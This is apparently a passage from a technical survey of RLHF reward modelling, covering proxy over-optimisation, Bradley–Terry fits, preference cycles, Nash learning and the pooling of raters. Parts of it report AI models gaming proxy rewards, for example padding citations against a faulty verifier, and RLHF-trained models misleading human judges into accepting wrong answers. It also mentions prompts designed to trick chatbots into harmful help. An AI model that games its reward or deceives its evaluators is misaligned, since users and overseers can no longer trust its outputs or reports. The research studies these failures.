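Noise in the proxy explains only part of these curves. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent normal noise of equal variance. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy will then score, on average, 1 point above average on the gold model, and the other point is noise. Under this model, the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the observed fall mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in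 that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies raised the peak. In best-of-n sampling, α and β both changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed and β fell. The peak is very sensitive to β. In the example above, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.08 moves the peak from d = 7.39 to d = 15.6 and raises its height from 0.74 to 1.25.

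Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar benefit with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge of short stories. Their proxies were language models that compare two stories and name the better one. Among proxies that answer without visible reasoning, the largest they tried, at 14 billion parameters, was the best for a 4-billion-parameter writing model.

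More comparisons also helped. Gao and colleagues' proxies of every size barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Making four passes over the same comparisons did not improve the gold score over one pass, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. They could not find a clean formula for the effect of data, and Aouad and colleagues set out to supply one.

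Aouad and colleagues treat the problem as picking the best of many draws from a normal distribution. The best of n draws is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and M comparisons cover at most 2M responses. The gold score can therefore grow only about as fast as √(log M), no matter how one uses the labels. A similar argument limits the gain to √(2·KL) standard deviations, so allowing a KL much larger than log M adds more risk than benefit.

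In their experiments, √(log M) fitted the peak gold scores far better than M or √M did. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0 per cent of the variance against 99.2 for √(log M). Under either formula the returns diminish quickly. Raising M, the number of comparisons, from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log M) only from 2.53 to 3.55. The theory gives a ceiling for the gold score but no formula for its decline.

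Gao and colleagues also hypothesised that two proxies with equal validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, and found weak support for this. Raychev and colleagues' results go against a simple version of that idea. Proxies that reasoned before answering matched the gold labels more often on a fixed set of stories, but the writing models trained with them reached a lower peak rating in seven of eight settings. As one reasoning proxy's accuracy rose from 79.2 to 82.3 per cent, the writing models trained with it got worse. The fixed set did not include the new responses the writing models learned to produce.

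Language model size had surprisingly little effect in the original experiments. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher gold score, but both peaked at almost the same KL. The experiments tested only two sizes, so this finding was tentative. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments with reasoning proxies, however, the 4-billion-parameter model peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter model around step 130. They measured training steps rather than KL, so the two results could still be consistent if the larger model moves further per step.

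A KL penalty did not help much either. It raised the proxy score at a given KL but left the gold score unchanged, so it had a similar effect to stopping early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their training settings. Coste and colleagues found that a penalty could prevent over-optimisation of a single proxy, but only at a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. When they trained five proxies and used the lowest of their scores, a weight of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss of performance.

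Developers can also collect new labels on the improved model's responses and train a new proxy. If the constants stay the same and the distances from each round add up, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts that splitting a distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by βd log k. In the example, four rounds would add 1.02 to the peak of 0.74.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Over-optimisation shrank but was still present after four rounds, and the gains levelled off after about three. These diminishing returns are consistent with log k, but the experiment did not test the formula. The most reliable procedure pooled all the labels and restarted from the original language model each round, so the distances did not accumulate across rounds. Continuing from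 the previous round's model is closer to what the formula assumes, but it did worst because a model that had over-optimised once did not recover.

### Errors that the design leaves out

The gold model and the proxies share the GPT-3 architecture, and each outputs one number per response. A proxy with enough parameters and data could in principle copy the gold model exactly. The experiments therefore measure the harm from proxies that are too small or are trained on too little data, but not the harm from cyclic preferences or from raters with different tastes, because a single gold score rules out both.

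Gao and colleagues also worry that reward models may be too similar for the results to carry over to people. If a proxy and the gold model overrate the same bad answers, the gold score keeps rising even when a human judge would object.

Some later designs loosen these restrictions. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model from the Llama family and proxies from the Qwen family, so the architectures differ, but both still output a single score. Raychev and colleagues used a gold judge that compares two stories directly, so its preferences could form cycles. But they summarised its verdicts by fitting a Bradley–Terry rating to each language model, which would hide cycles among individual stories. Their gold judge and proxies also all came from the Qwen family.

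That similarity may have affected the results. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from the most successful version of the writing model began with the same line, yet the gold judge still rated them highly. When a different judge compared stories from models trained with and without a reasoning proxy, the stories from models trained without one won only 42 of 80 comparisons, too few to confirm the gold judge's ranking.

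### People and answer keys as the gold standard

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported the same rise and fall with human judges before anyone used a gold model. The researchers optimised language models to different degrees against one reward model, then asked people to compare the models' summaries with reference summaries written by humans. Light optimisation improved the models' summaries, but strong optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's predictions ran opposite to people's choices. The experiment included only a handful of models, enough to establish the shape of the curve but too few to check a formula.

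Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, tested the start of the curve more precisely. They weighted texts that several people had already rated in proportion to e^(t·r), where r is a text's proxy score, so a larger t shifts weight toward higher-scoring texts. For small t, the average human rating changes in proportion to t, while the KL divergence grows in proportion to t². The gain is therefore proportional to √KL at first, with a correction proportional to KL. This has the same form as the best-of-n formula, except that the correction can also be positive.

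On a set of rated summaries, the average gain at a KL of 0.10 was 0.215 rating points. A forecast from the √KL term alone was off by 0.031 on average, and adding the correction reduced the error to 0.017. This is good evidence that the early part of the law applies to human ratings. The evidence doesn't cover the peak, since even choosing the best of two draws gives a KL of about 0.19, which is outside the tested range.

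Mathematics problems provide a gold standard that needs no rater. *AgentV-RL* (2026) includes best-of-n results for two reward models on questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. With the weaker model, accuracy fell from 43.1 per cent at 32 draws to 41.4 at 64 and 39.3 at 128. With the stronger one, it rose from 50.9 to 51.4 and then 54.3 per cent over the same numbers of draws. This fits the idea that better proxies delay the peak, but the evidence is suggestive at best, because accuracy with the weaker model did not decline steadily on the other three benchmarks.

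Training against a faulty checker gives a clearer result. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used an exact checker for the true reward and trained a language model on a proxy that could not detect padding. The model cited more and more material, and the proxy reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With a different proxy, which checked only the final decision, the model got full marks almost immediately. It then had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 training steps, and the true reward fell only slightly.

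The kind of error matters more than its frequency. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model of about a billion parameters on school mathematics problems. Exact rewards raised accuracy from 18.3 to 44.4 per cent. With 10 per cent of the rewards reversed at random, accuracy still reached 42.1 and 45.9 per cent in two runs. Rewarding only correct formatting produced about a third of the improvement seen with exact rewards, although the model learned the format almost perfectly. Random errors in labels tend to cancel out over many examples, which may also be why Bradley–Terry sampling affected Aouad and colleagues' trend so little.

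Human approval can itself be a faulty proxy. Gao and colleagues called this the main limitation of their design, because their gold score represents what annotators choose, not what they would want on reflection. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between approval and correctness by giving people three to ten minutes to judge answers that the researchers could check. RLHF made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on reading questions and 18.3 per cent on programming tasks. An experiment that used these people's judgments as its ground truth would therefore have recorded an improvement.

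## Preferences that no single score can reproduce

A real judge, unlike most of the gold models in these experiments, may have preferences that no set of scores can match, however large the network that computes the scores. This depends only on the preference probabilities, and can be tested by comparing three responses at a time.

### The triangle test

Take three responses to the same prompt and let f(y,y′) be the log-odds that y beats y′. Under the Bradley–Terry model each of these is a difference between two scores, so going round the triangle gives

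f(a,b) + f(b,c) + f(c,a) = r(a) − r(b) + r(b) − r(c) + r(c) − r(a) = 0.

Conversely, if the sum is zero for every triangle, we can pick any response y₀ as a benchmark and define r(y) as f(y,y₀). The triangle of y, y′ and y₀ then gives f(y,y′) = r(y) − r(y′), which is the Bradley–Terry model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* and use it to measure how far preferences depart from the model.

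Bradley–Terry scores can't reproduce a cycle of preferences, because they require the log-odds around any loop to sum to zero. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 0.8, all three log-odds are log 4, or about 1.39, and they sum to 4.16. Pooling the choices of people who each have a consistent ranking can also produce a cycle, though not one this strong.

Even preferences with a perfectly consistent ranking can fail to fit the Bradley–Terry model. A judge who always sees that a is better than b and b better than c, but ticks the wrong box one time in ten, will choose a over b, b over c and a over c with probability 0.9 each. The log-odds of each win are log 9, or 2.20, so the sum around the triangle is 2.20 + 2.20 − 2.20 = 2.20, but the model requires zero. Given the first two probabilities, a would have to beat c at odds of 81 to 1, a probability of 0.988. The model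 therefore requires the judge to make fewer errors on the easy pair, a and c, than on the two harder ones, but this judge's error rate is the same on all three.

### How much the misfit costs

Wills and colleagues call the sum around a triangle its curl. Their overall measure, the triangle-curl, averages the squared curl over prompts and over three responses drawn independently from the source of the training pairs. If the three responses in our examples are equally common, three draws all differ with probability 2/9, and otherwise the curl is zero. The triangle-curl is therefore 2/9 × 2.20² = 1.07 for the judge who slips and 2/9 × 4.16² = 3.84 for the cycle.

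They use this number to bound the excess loss, which is the gap between the lowest loss any set of scores can reach and the loss of a classifier that knows every pair's true preference probability. The loss is the usual one for reward models and DPO. If nothing limits the scores, the excess is at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl. If all the true and fitted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess is at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl.

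| Judge | Triangle-curl | Lower bound | Actual excess loss | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips one time in ten (δ = 0.03) | 1.07 | 0.0002 | 0.016 | 0.045 |
| Cycle at 0.8 (δ = 0.19) | 3.84 | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.160 |

The lower bound is loose, especially for the judge who slips, but what matters is that it is above zero. A real network adds error because it can't compute the ideal scores perfectly. Wills and colleagues show that this added error shrinks towards zero as the network gets deeper and wider, while the error due to the curl stays the same. More labels don't remove the curl error either. The DPO failure that Gopalan and colleagues describe is different, because there the true scores existed and a more flexible language model could have expressed them.

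Nobody yet has a practical way to measure the triangle-curl of a preference dataset, and Wills and colleagues leave this to future work. One difficulty is that subtle violations take many labels to detect. With 100 independent judgements of each pair, the estimated curl for the judge who slips would have a standard error of about 0.58, small enough to detect a curl of 2.20. But if a beats b with probability 0.6, b beats c with 0.7 and a beats c with 0.75 instead of the 0.778 that Bradley–Terry requires, the curl is only 0.15, and it would take about 2,400 judgements per pair to put that two standard errors from zero. Noise also inflates the average of the squared estimates, so a naive calculation would show some curl even in data from a true Bradley–Terry judge.

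### What a fitted model recovers

Developers fit Bradley–Terry scores whether or not the model is true. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what they get. Up to constants that don't depend on the scores, the expected training loss equals

the average over compared pairs of KL(true probability ‖ fitted probability),

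where each probability describes a single win-or-lose outcome. Fitting therefore projects the true preferences onto the Bradley–Terry family, with the same weighting by how often each pair appears that misled DPO in the example from Gopalan and colleagues.

For the judge who slips, with all three pairs equally common, the closest Bradley–Terry model has a score gap of 1.63 between a and b and between b and c. It predicts that a beats b and b beats c with probability 0.84 each, and that a beats c with probability 0.96, when all three should be 0.9. The model ranks the responses correctly, but its probabilities are too low for the adjacent pairs and too high for a and c.

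These numbers can be checked with a result from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024). If both responses in each pair are independent draws from the same source, the best fit gives every response the correct average win probability against that source. Response a should win 90 per cent of its contests with the other two, and the average of 0.84 and 0.96 is 0.9. Bradley's taste test had the same property.

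In the cycle, each response wins half of its contests with the other two. Equal sampling therefore gives all three the same score, and the fitted model predicts a 50–50 split for every pair when the true split is 80–20. Unequal sampling produces more confident mistakes. The table shows the best fit for different shares of comparisons between c and a, with the remaining data split equally between the other two pairs.

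| Share of comparisons between c and a | Fitted: a beats b | Fitted: b beats c | Fitted: c beats a | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.06 | a |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.20 | a |
| 33.3% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.62 | c |

Every row uses the same judge. When nobody compares c with a, the model multiplies the odds for the other two pairs, 4 × 4 = 16, which gives a probability of 0.94 that a beats c, while the true probability is 0.2. A few comparisons of c with a don't correct this. When they make up 10 per cent of the comparisons, the model still predicts that a beats c four times in five.

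The error in the top row is also the hardest to catch, because the fit reproduces both pairs in the data perfectly and held-out comparisons from the same source would not reveal it. Pukdee and colleagues define a match with the Bradley–Terry model only over pairs that the dataset compares, so these data count as a match. They prove that fitting then recovers the true probabilities, but only for the compared pairs. The error arises when the model fills in missing comparisons, which was its main practical attraction in taste tests.

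### A dataset that guarantees a fit

Pukdee and colleagues also show that a Bradley–Terry fit exists if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses are independent of each other. The score of a response y is then log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)), where p₊(y) is the probability that y appears as the preferred response and p₋(y) is the probability that it appears as the rejected one.

A developer can meet this condition by drawing every preferred response from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model. Suppose the strong model produces a, b and c with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the weak one with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. In pairs of a and b, the odds that a is the preferred response are (0.6 × 0.3)/(0.3 × 0.1) = 6, and the scores of a, b and c are log 6, 0 and −log 6. These scores satisfy the triangle test exactly, but they reflect only how much more likely one model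 is than the other to write each response. Nobody has compared the responses, so a good fit on such data is no evidence that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The condition isn't necessary, either. When a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model labels random pairs, we can usually infer something about the winning response from the losing one, so the two are not independent. Pukdee and colleagues show only that some other dataset with the same preference probabilities would meet the condition.

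### Scores that change with the source of the responses

Even if every pair of responses is compared, the fitted scores can depend on how often each response appears. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the best fit fails to match the true preferences, some other distribution over the same responses gives different score gaps. In their proof, if the fit is wrong about y against y′, making y′ more common changes y's true average win rate and its fitted one by different amounts, so the old scores are no longer the best fit.

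In the cycle, suppose a language model produces a half the time and b and c a quarter of the time each. Against this model's responses, a wins 50 per cent of comparisons, b wins 42.5 per cent and c wins 57.5 per cent. The fitted scores are 0 for a, −0.31 for b and 0.31 for c. The highest score goes to c because it beats a, the model's most common response. Training on these scores would make c more common. Once c made up half of the model's responses and a and b a quarter each, scores fitted to new labels would rank b first. Once b became the most common response, they would rank a first. Repeated rounds of RLHF could therefore keep moving the model around the cycle without ever settling.

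Munos and colleagues argue that developers should therefore train a preference classifier that takes both responses as input. The probability that one response beats another does not depend on what else the language model produces, so labels from earlier rounds stay valid. They concede that the advantage is smaller in practice, since a classifier trained on limited data is also more accurate where its training pairs are dense.

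### A model that no opponent beats

A preference classifier gives no score to maximise, so training needs a new goal. Munos and colleagues propose looking for the language model with the best win rate against its worst opponent:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′),

where P(π beats π′) is the win rate of π when π′ supplies the other response. This is a game between two players who each choose a language model. Because the players are in the same position, the solution guarantees a win rate of at least one half against every opponent. It is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and the approach is called Nash learning from human feedback.

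We can solve it for the cycle by hand. Let the model produce a, b and c with probabilities p_a, p_b and p_c. If an opponent always produces a, it wins with probability 0.5p_a + 0.8p_b + 0.2p_c, which is at most one half only if p_b is no greater than p_c. The same limit requires p_c to be no greater than p_a if the opponent always produces b, and p_a to be no greater than p_b if it always produces c. All three conditions hold only if the model produces each response a third of the time, and then every opponent wins exactly half of its comparisons.

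A small change in the preferences shows how the Nash solution differs from maximising a score. If a beats b with probability 0.81 instead of 0.8, and all pairs are sampled equally, a scores slightly higher than b and c. RLHF without a KL penalty would then always produce a, and an opponent that always produces c would beat it 80 per cent of the time. The Nash solution moves only to 0.330 for a, 0.330 for b and 0.341 for c. When some response beats every other, as a does for the judge who slips, the Nash solution always produces that response.

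The solution is less appealing when the cycle is uneven. Suppose a beats b with probability 0.8, b beats c with 0.7 and c beats a with 0.6. The Nash probabilities are then 1/3 for a, 1/6 for b and 1/2 for c. Half of the output is c, even though c wins only 45 per cent of its contests with the other two, because c is the only response that beats a more than half the time. That may reasonably not matter to a user who sees one answer to one question.

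The Nash solution can also be unstable. Munos and colleagues argue that it changes smoothly as preferences shift, which holds as long as the cycle lasts. But if c beats a with probability 0.45 instead of 0.6, a beats everything, and the solution jumps to producing a every time. This jump matters in practice because 0.6 and 0.45 are hard to tell apart with fewer than about a hundred labels on the pair.

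### Finding the equilibrium

The obvious way to reach the equilibrium is self-play, in which the language model trains against its own latest version. In the cycle, this has the same problem as repeated RLHF, because a model that mostly produces *a* learns to produce *c*, then *b*, then *a* again. The average of all the past versions approaches the equilibrium, but storing and sampling from many large language models takes a lot of memory and compute. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, notes that the final version converges only if the updates are conservative.

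Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, adds a KL penalty for both players and trains against a blend of the current model and the reference model. If η is the step size, each round forms the blend

m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ),

and the new model is proportional to m(y) · e^(η·P(y beats m)). Responses that do well against the blend become more common, and the pull towards the reference model damps the circling. They prove that the latest version converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game, with an error, measured in KL divergence, that shrinks at least as fast as 1/T after T rounds.

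The penalty shifts the equilibrium slightly. In the cycle at 0.8, suppose the reference model produces *a* half the time and *b* and *c* a quarter of the time each. At β = 0.1, the solution is about 0.373, 0.258 and 0.369 for *a*, *b* and *c*, and an opponent that always produces *c* beats it 53.5 per cent of the time. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, show that a different update reaches the original equilibrium without a penalty, and that the latest version converges exponentially fast after an initial phase. Their proof requires an equilibrium that gives every response some probability, which the cycle has. It would not cover a prompt where most possible responses are so poor that they have zero probability at equilibrium.

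Everything so far assumes that someone has already trained a good preference classifier. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need one and instead searches for informative responses during training.

Another option is to leave the language model unchanged. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) draws N responses to a prompt, compares every pair with a preference classifier, and solves the resulting N-by-N game as a linear programme. The method then samples one of the N responses using the probabilities from the solution. On a summarisation task, it matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model.

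Their guarantee concerns the duality gap, which is the best opponent's win rate minus the system's own win rate against that opponent. In the cycle, always producing a has a gap of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the equal mixture has a gap of zero. They prove that the gap is at most 3εC, where ε is the typical error of the preference classifier and C is one divided by the probability of the language model's rarest response. With three equally likely responses and an error of 0.05, the bound is 0.45. With real text, a particular paragraph may have a probability far below one in a billion, which puts the bound far above 1, the largest possible gap. The bound is then uninformative, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

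### Results with language models

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The model trained with a weight of 0.125 on the reference model in the blend beat an RLHF model in 59.8 per cent of comparisons. A model trained by plain self-play beat the same RLHF model in 48.9 per cent, and one trained only against the starting model did so in 14.8 per cent. They caution that the comparison with RLHF isn't fair, because the two methods learned from different kinds of preference model that may differ in quality, and because they did not tune the settings for each method.

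Cycles probably don't explain the result. The best Nash-MD model beat each of the 13 other models in the experiment, so a plain ranking would also have put it first. A single score per model may not fit the results, since the RLHF model beat the model trained against the starting point slightly more often (85.2 per cent) than Nash-MD did (83.7 per cent). But that difference could be noise, and win rates averaged over many prompts need not obey the Bradley–Terry formula even if the preferences on each prompt do.

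*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a reimplementation of Direct Nash Optimization, whose theoretical version converges on average to the Nash equilibrium. Three rounds raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against GPT-4o from 31.7 to 45.3 per cent, after a correction for the judge's bias towards long answers. The win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 6.8 to 18.4 per cent.

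The practical version, though, is repeated DPO. In each round, GPT-4o rates every response, and the training pairs are responses whose ratings differ by enough. Labels made from ratings cannot form a cycle, so the training data never contain the cyclic preferences that Nash learning was designed to handle. Tsai and colleagues say that the theoretical guarantees do not apply to the practical version. GPT-4o also wrote some of the training responses and judged the results, and each result comes from one run. When they left out GPT-4o's own responses in a separate set of runs, the win rate was 6 to 10 points lower, which suggests that imitating a stronger model accounts for a good part of the gain.

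*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the instability problem by treating the estimated preference probabilities as uncertain. It looks for the model with the best win rate when an adversary chooses both the opponent and the probabilities, which must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the estimates. The algorithm trains the language model, its opponent and the altered probabilities together, along with a penalty on the adversary for the alterations.

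The first test used 60 artificial cycles of three responses, each with one narrow preference, between 51.5 and 54 per cent, and two strong ones. With the adversary's limit at 0.2, the ordinary Nash solution had a worst-case value 0.032 below the best possible, while the robust solution came within 0.0014. But models trained for a limit of 0.4 did worse on average than the ordinary solution when the real change was only 0.05 or 0.1, so a developer has to guess roughly how wrong the estimates are to set the limit.

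They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise Reddit posts, using PairRM as the pairwise judge, and had three other language models compare the results. The robust version beat Nash-MD in five of six settings, with win rates from 57.7 to 73.2 per cent, and tied in the sixth at 49.2. No single limit worked best according to all three models. The robust version also trains a separate opponent instead of using Nash-MD's blend, so some of the gain may come from that change. Unlike most of these studies, they checked that PairRM departs from the Bradley–Terry model. The closest set of scores missed its probabilities by about three percentage points on average, and 1.4 per cent of triples were cycles. So few cycles are unlikely to account for win rates above 70 per cent.

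### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues accept that the Bradley–Terry model can't represent cycles, but they argue that only the order of its scores matters, so any increasing transformation of the true score would suffice. They assume that a true score exists and that annotators are more likely to choose the better response when the gap between the true scores is larger, but they don't assume a particular formula for how much more likely.

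The judge who slips is a limiting case of this, in which the error rate is the same at every gap. The fitted scores get all three probabilities wrong, but best-of-n sampling would still return the best response it drew. Training without a KL penalty would also end up producing response *a* every time, which is the right answer against any anchor.

The published version of the paper, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), therefore replaces the Bradley–Terry model with an ordinary classifier. The classifier takes one response at a time and predicts whether it was the preferred one in its pair. The log-odds of that prediction serve as the score. For the judge who slips, the three responses win 90, 50 and 10 per cent of their contests, so the classifier gives them scores of 2.20, 0 and −2.20. The order is the same as in the Bradley–Terry fit,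 but the gaps are wider. In the cycle, the classifier gives all three responses equal scores if the pairs are sampled equally, but ranks a first if nobody compares c with a. So even without the Bradley–Terry formula, the scores depend on which pairs the dataset contains.

The condition for their formal guarantee is also hard to meet. The learned order must agree with more than 85 per cent of the annotators' labels, but Bradley–Terry reward models agree with only about 70 per cent of human labels.

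When training includes a KL penalty, the gaps between scores matter as well as their order. If one reward model scores three responses 0, 1 and 2 and another scores them 0, 1 and 4, no choice of β makes the two trained models the same. Even a reward model with the correct gaps may not lead to the highest win rate. In the three-response environment, average score and win rate ranked two imperfect models differently. Munos and colleagues show that average score and win rate can also be maximized by different mixtures of responses when a constraint limits which mixtures a language model can produce.

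A more basic problem is that fitted scores can get the order wrong even without a cycle. Suppose a beats both b and c with probability 0.55, and b beats c with probability 0.95. Response a beats each rival more than half the time, so the Nash solution is to produce it every time. But if all pairs are sampled equally, a wins 55 per cent of its comparisons and b wins 70 per cent, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks b first. It predicts that b beats a 61 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 45 per cent. Response a is the better choice if the goal is a response that no rival beats more than half the time, and b is better if the goal is the highest win rate against a random rival. If the judge truly followed the Bradley–Terry model, the same response would always meet both goals, so a developer who relies on the model never has to choose between them.

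## Raters who want different things

Pooled preference labels can break the Bradley–Terry model even when each rater follows it exactly, if the raters have different scores for the same responses. Most preference datasets pool labels this way, because developers train the reward model on which response won but not on who chose it.

### How pooling breaks the model

Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when no individual rater's preferences do. Suppose three equal groups of raters score a, b and c. The first group gives them 4, 2 and 0 respectively, the second gives 0, 4 and 2, and the third gives 2, 0 and 4. When raters compare a with b, the first and third groups choose a with probability σ(2), or 0.881, and the second does so with probability σ(−4), or 0.018, for an average of 0.593. By symmetry, the pool chooses b over c, and c over a, with the same average probability.

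The strength of such a cycle is limited. On any one occasion, a rater's noisy impressions rank the three responses, and in any ranking at most two of the claims "a beats b", "b beats c" and "c beats a" are true. The three pooled probabilities therefore add up to at most 2, so the smallest is at most two thirds, and no pool of Bradley–Terry raters could produce a cycle in which every probability is 0.8.

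As with the earlier cycle, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives the three responses equal scores, although each rater would choose their favourite over their least favourite 98 times in 100. The tie is still a reasonable summary, since the three responses have the same average score across raters.

A pool of raters can violate the model even when they all agree on the ranking. Suppose everyone prefers a to b and b to c, but the score gap at each step is 1 for half the raters and 3 for the other half. The pool chooses a over b and b over c, each with probability 0.842. The odds rule then requires a probability of 0.966 for a over c, but the actual probability is 0.939, so the pool fails the triangle test of Wills and colleagues.

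A reward model may miss a cycle in the pooled preferences, because it must give the same score to responses with the same features. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the excess loss of such a model exactly into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost is the mismatch between the fitted scores and the pooled preferences that remain visible through the features.

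Their example is a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each with probability two thirds. If the features cannot distinguish a from c, the cycle cannot be detected. Response b loses to a two times in three and beats c two times in three, so it appears to win half its contests against a single kind of opponent. All the excess loss is then embedding loss. If the features distinguish all three responses, the embedding loss is zero, but no scores fit the cycle, so all the excess loss is agreement cost. The total excess loss is about 0.038 in both cases.

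In experiments with simulated raters, joke ratings and sushi rankings, Dong and colleagues found that adding dimensions lowered the embedding loss and raised the agreement cost. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, but this is weak support for using coarser features. If the richer features include all the information in the coarser ones, the best-fitting scores need not depend on the extra detail, so the total loss cannot be higher with the richer features. An intermediate optimum must have another cause, such as imperfect fitting.

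### A mild majority against an intense minority

Pooling also discards most of the information about how strongly raters prefer one response to another. Suppose 60 per cent of raters favour response A by 3 score units and 40 per cent favour response B by 6. The majority chooses A 95 per cent of the time and the minority almost never does, so A wins 57 per cent of the pooled comparisons. Yet B's average score is higher by 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.6 units.

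If the minority cared twice as much, A's share would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point. The logistic curve is nearly flat at these gaps, so the minority already choose B almost every time. With gaps a tenth as large (0.3 and 0.6), the curve is nearly straight and B wins 51 per cent of comparisons, in line with the average scores. The harm from pooling therefore depends on how one-sided individual raters' choices are.

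The average of different people's Bradley–Terry scores measures welfare only if everyone's choices are equally noisy for a given difference in benefit. A score gap measures how consistently a rater chooses one response over another, and a careful rater with a slight preference can be more consistent than a hurried rater with a strong one.

### Why the fitted ranking is a Borda ranking

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out which ranking a Bradley–Terry fit produces in general. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater received. It proves that scores fitted to unlimited comparisons of uniformly drawn pairs rank the responses by Borda score, which is a response's average probability of winning against the others.

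The proof uses the balance from Bradley's taste test, where each item's fitted wins equal its actual wins. If a contest between a response and its own copy counts as half a win, the fitted average win probability of a response with score r is the average of σ(r − r(c)) over all responses c. This average is the same increasing function of r for every response. Since the fitted averages equal the actual ones, a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also allow a penalty on large scores, which ensures that a best fit exists when one response always wins. The penalty adds another increasing term in r, so the order is unchanged.

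If both responses are drawn independently from a language model, the same reasoning gives a Borda score that weights each opponent by how often the model produces it. The theorem determines the order of the scores but not the gaps between them.

If raters always choose the response they like better, a response's Borda score is the average percentile at which they rank it among all the candidates. A rater's favourite therefore counts the same whether the rater likes it slightly more than the alternatives or much more.

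Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a hypothetical chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which is slightly more convenient for most users but a serious loss for students who need the money.

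If hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response's utility, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility. Otherwise, the two rankings can differ, even when the majority on every pair prefers the response with the higher average utility.

In a small simulation, the responses were numbers between 0 and 1. A response below 0.8 had a utility equal to its number. Above 0.8, the utility was twice the number for half the raters and zero for the other half, so the average utility was still the number itself. The fitted scores followed the Borda scores rather than the average utility. Response 0.79 had a Borda score of about 0.89, while response 0.9 had a score of only 0.5 because half the raters put it at or near the bottom.

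### A reward model that represents disagreement

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is to give each response a distribution of scores. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and training minimises

−log Φ((μ(chosen) − μ(rejected)) / √(s(chosen)² + s(rejected)²)).

A response that some raters love and others hate can then have a wide distribution of scores, no matter how much data the network receives. A second, categorical version gives a probability to each of several fixed score levels.

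They tested both versions on Anthropic's data, where half the labels record which reply was more helpful and half record which was less harmful. The reward model's input does not show which of the two a label records. For the test, they used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, each paired with one safe reply and one harmful reply, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply higher.

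| Reward model | Labels used | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes from the cautious choice in the last row, judging a response by the low end of its score distribution. Using the distribution's average was worse than the standard model. The distributions still reflected the mixture of questions, however. The responses themselves explained 0.63 of the score variation for helpfulness labels alone and 0.53 for harmlessness labels alone, but 0.41 for the two together.

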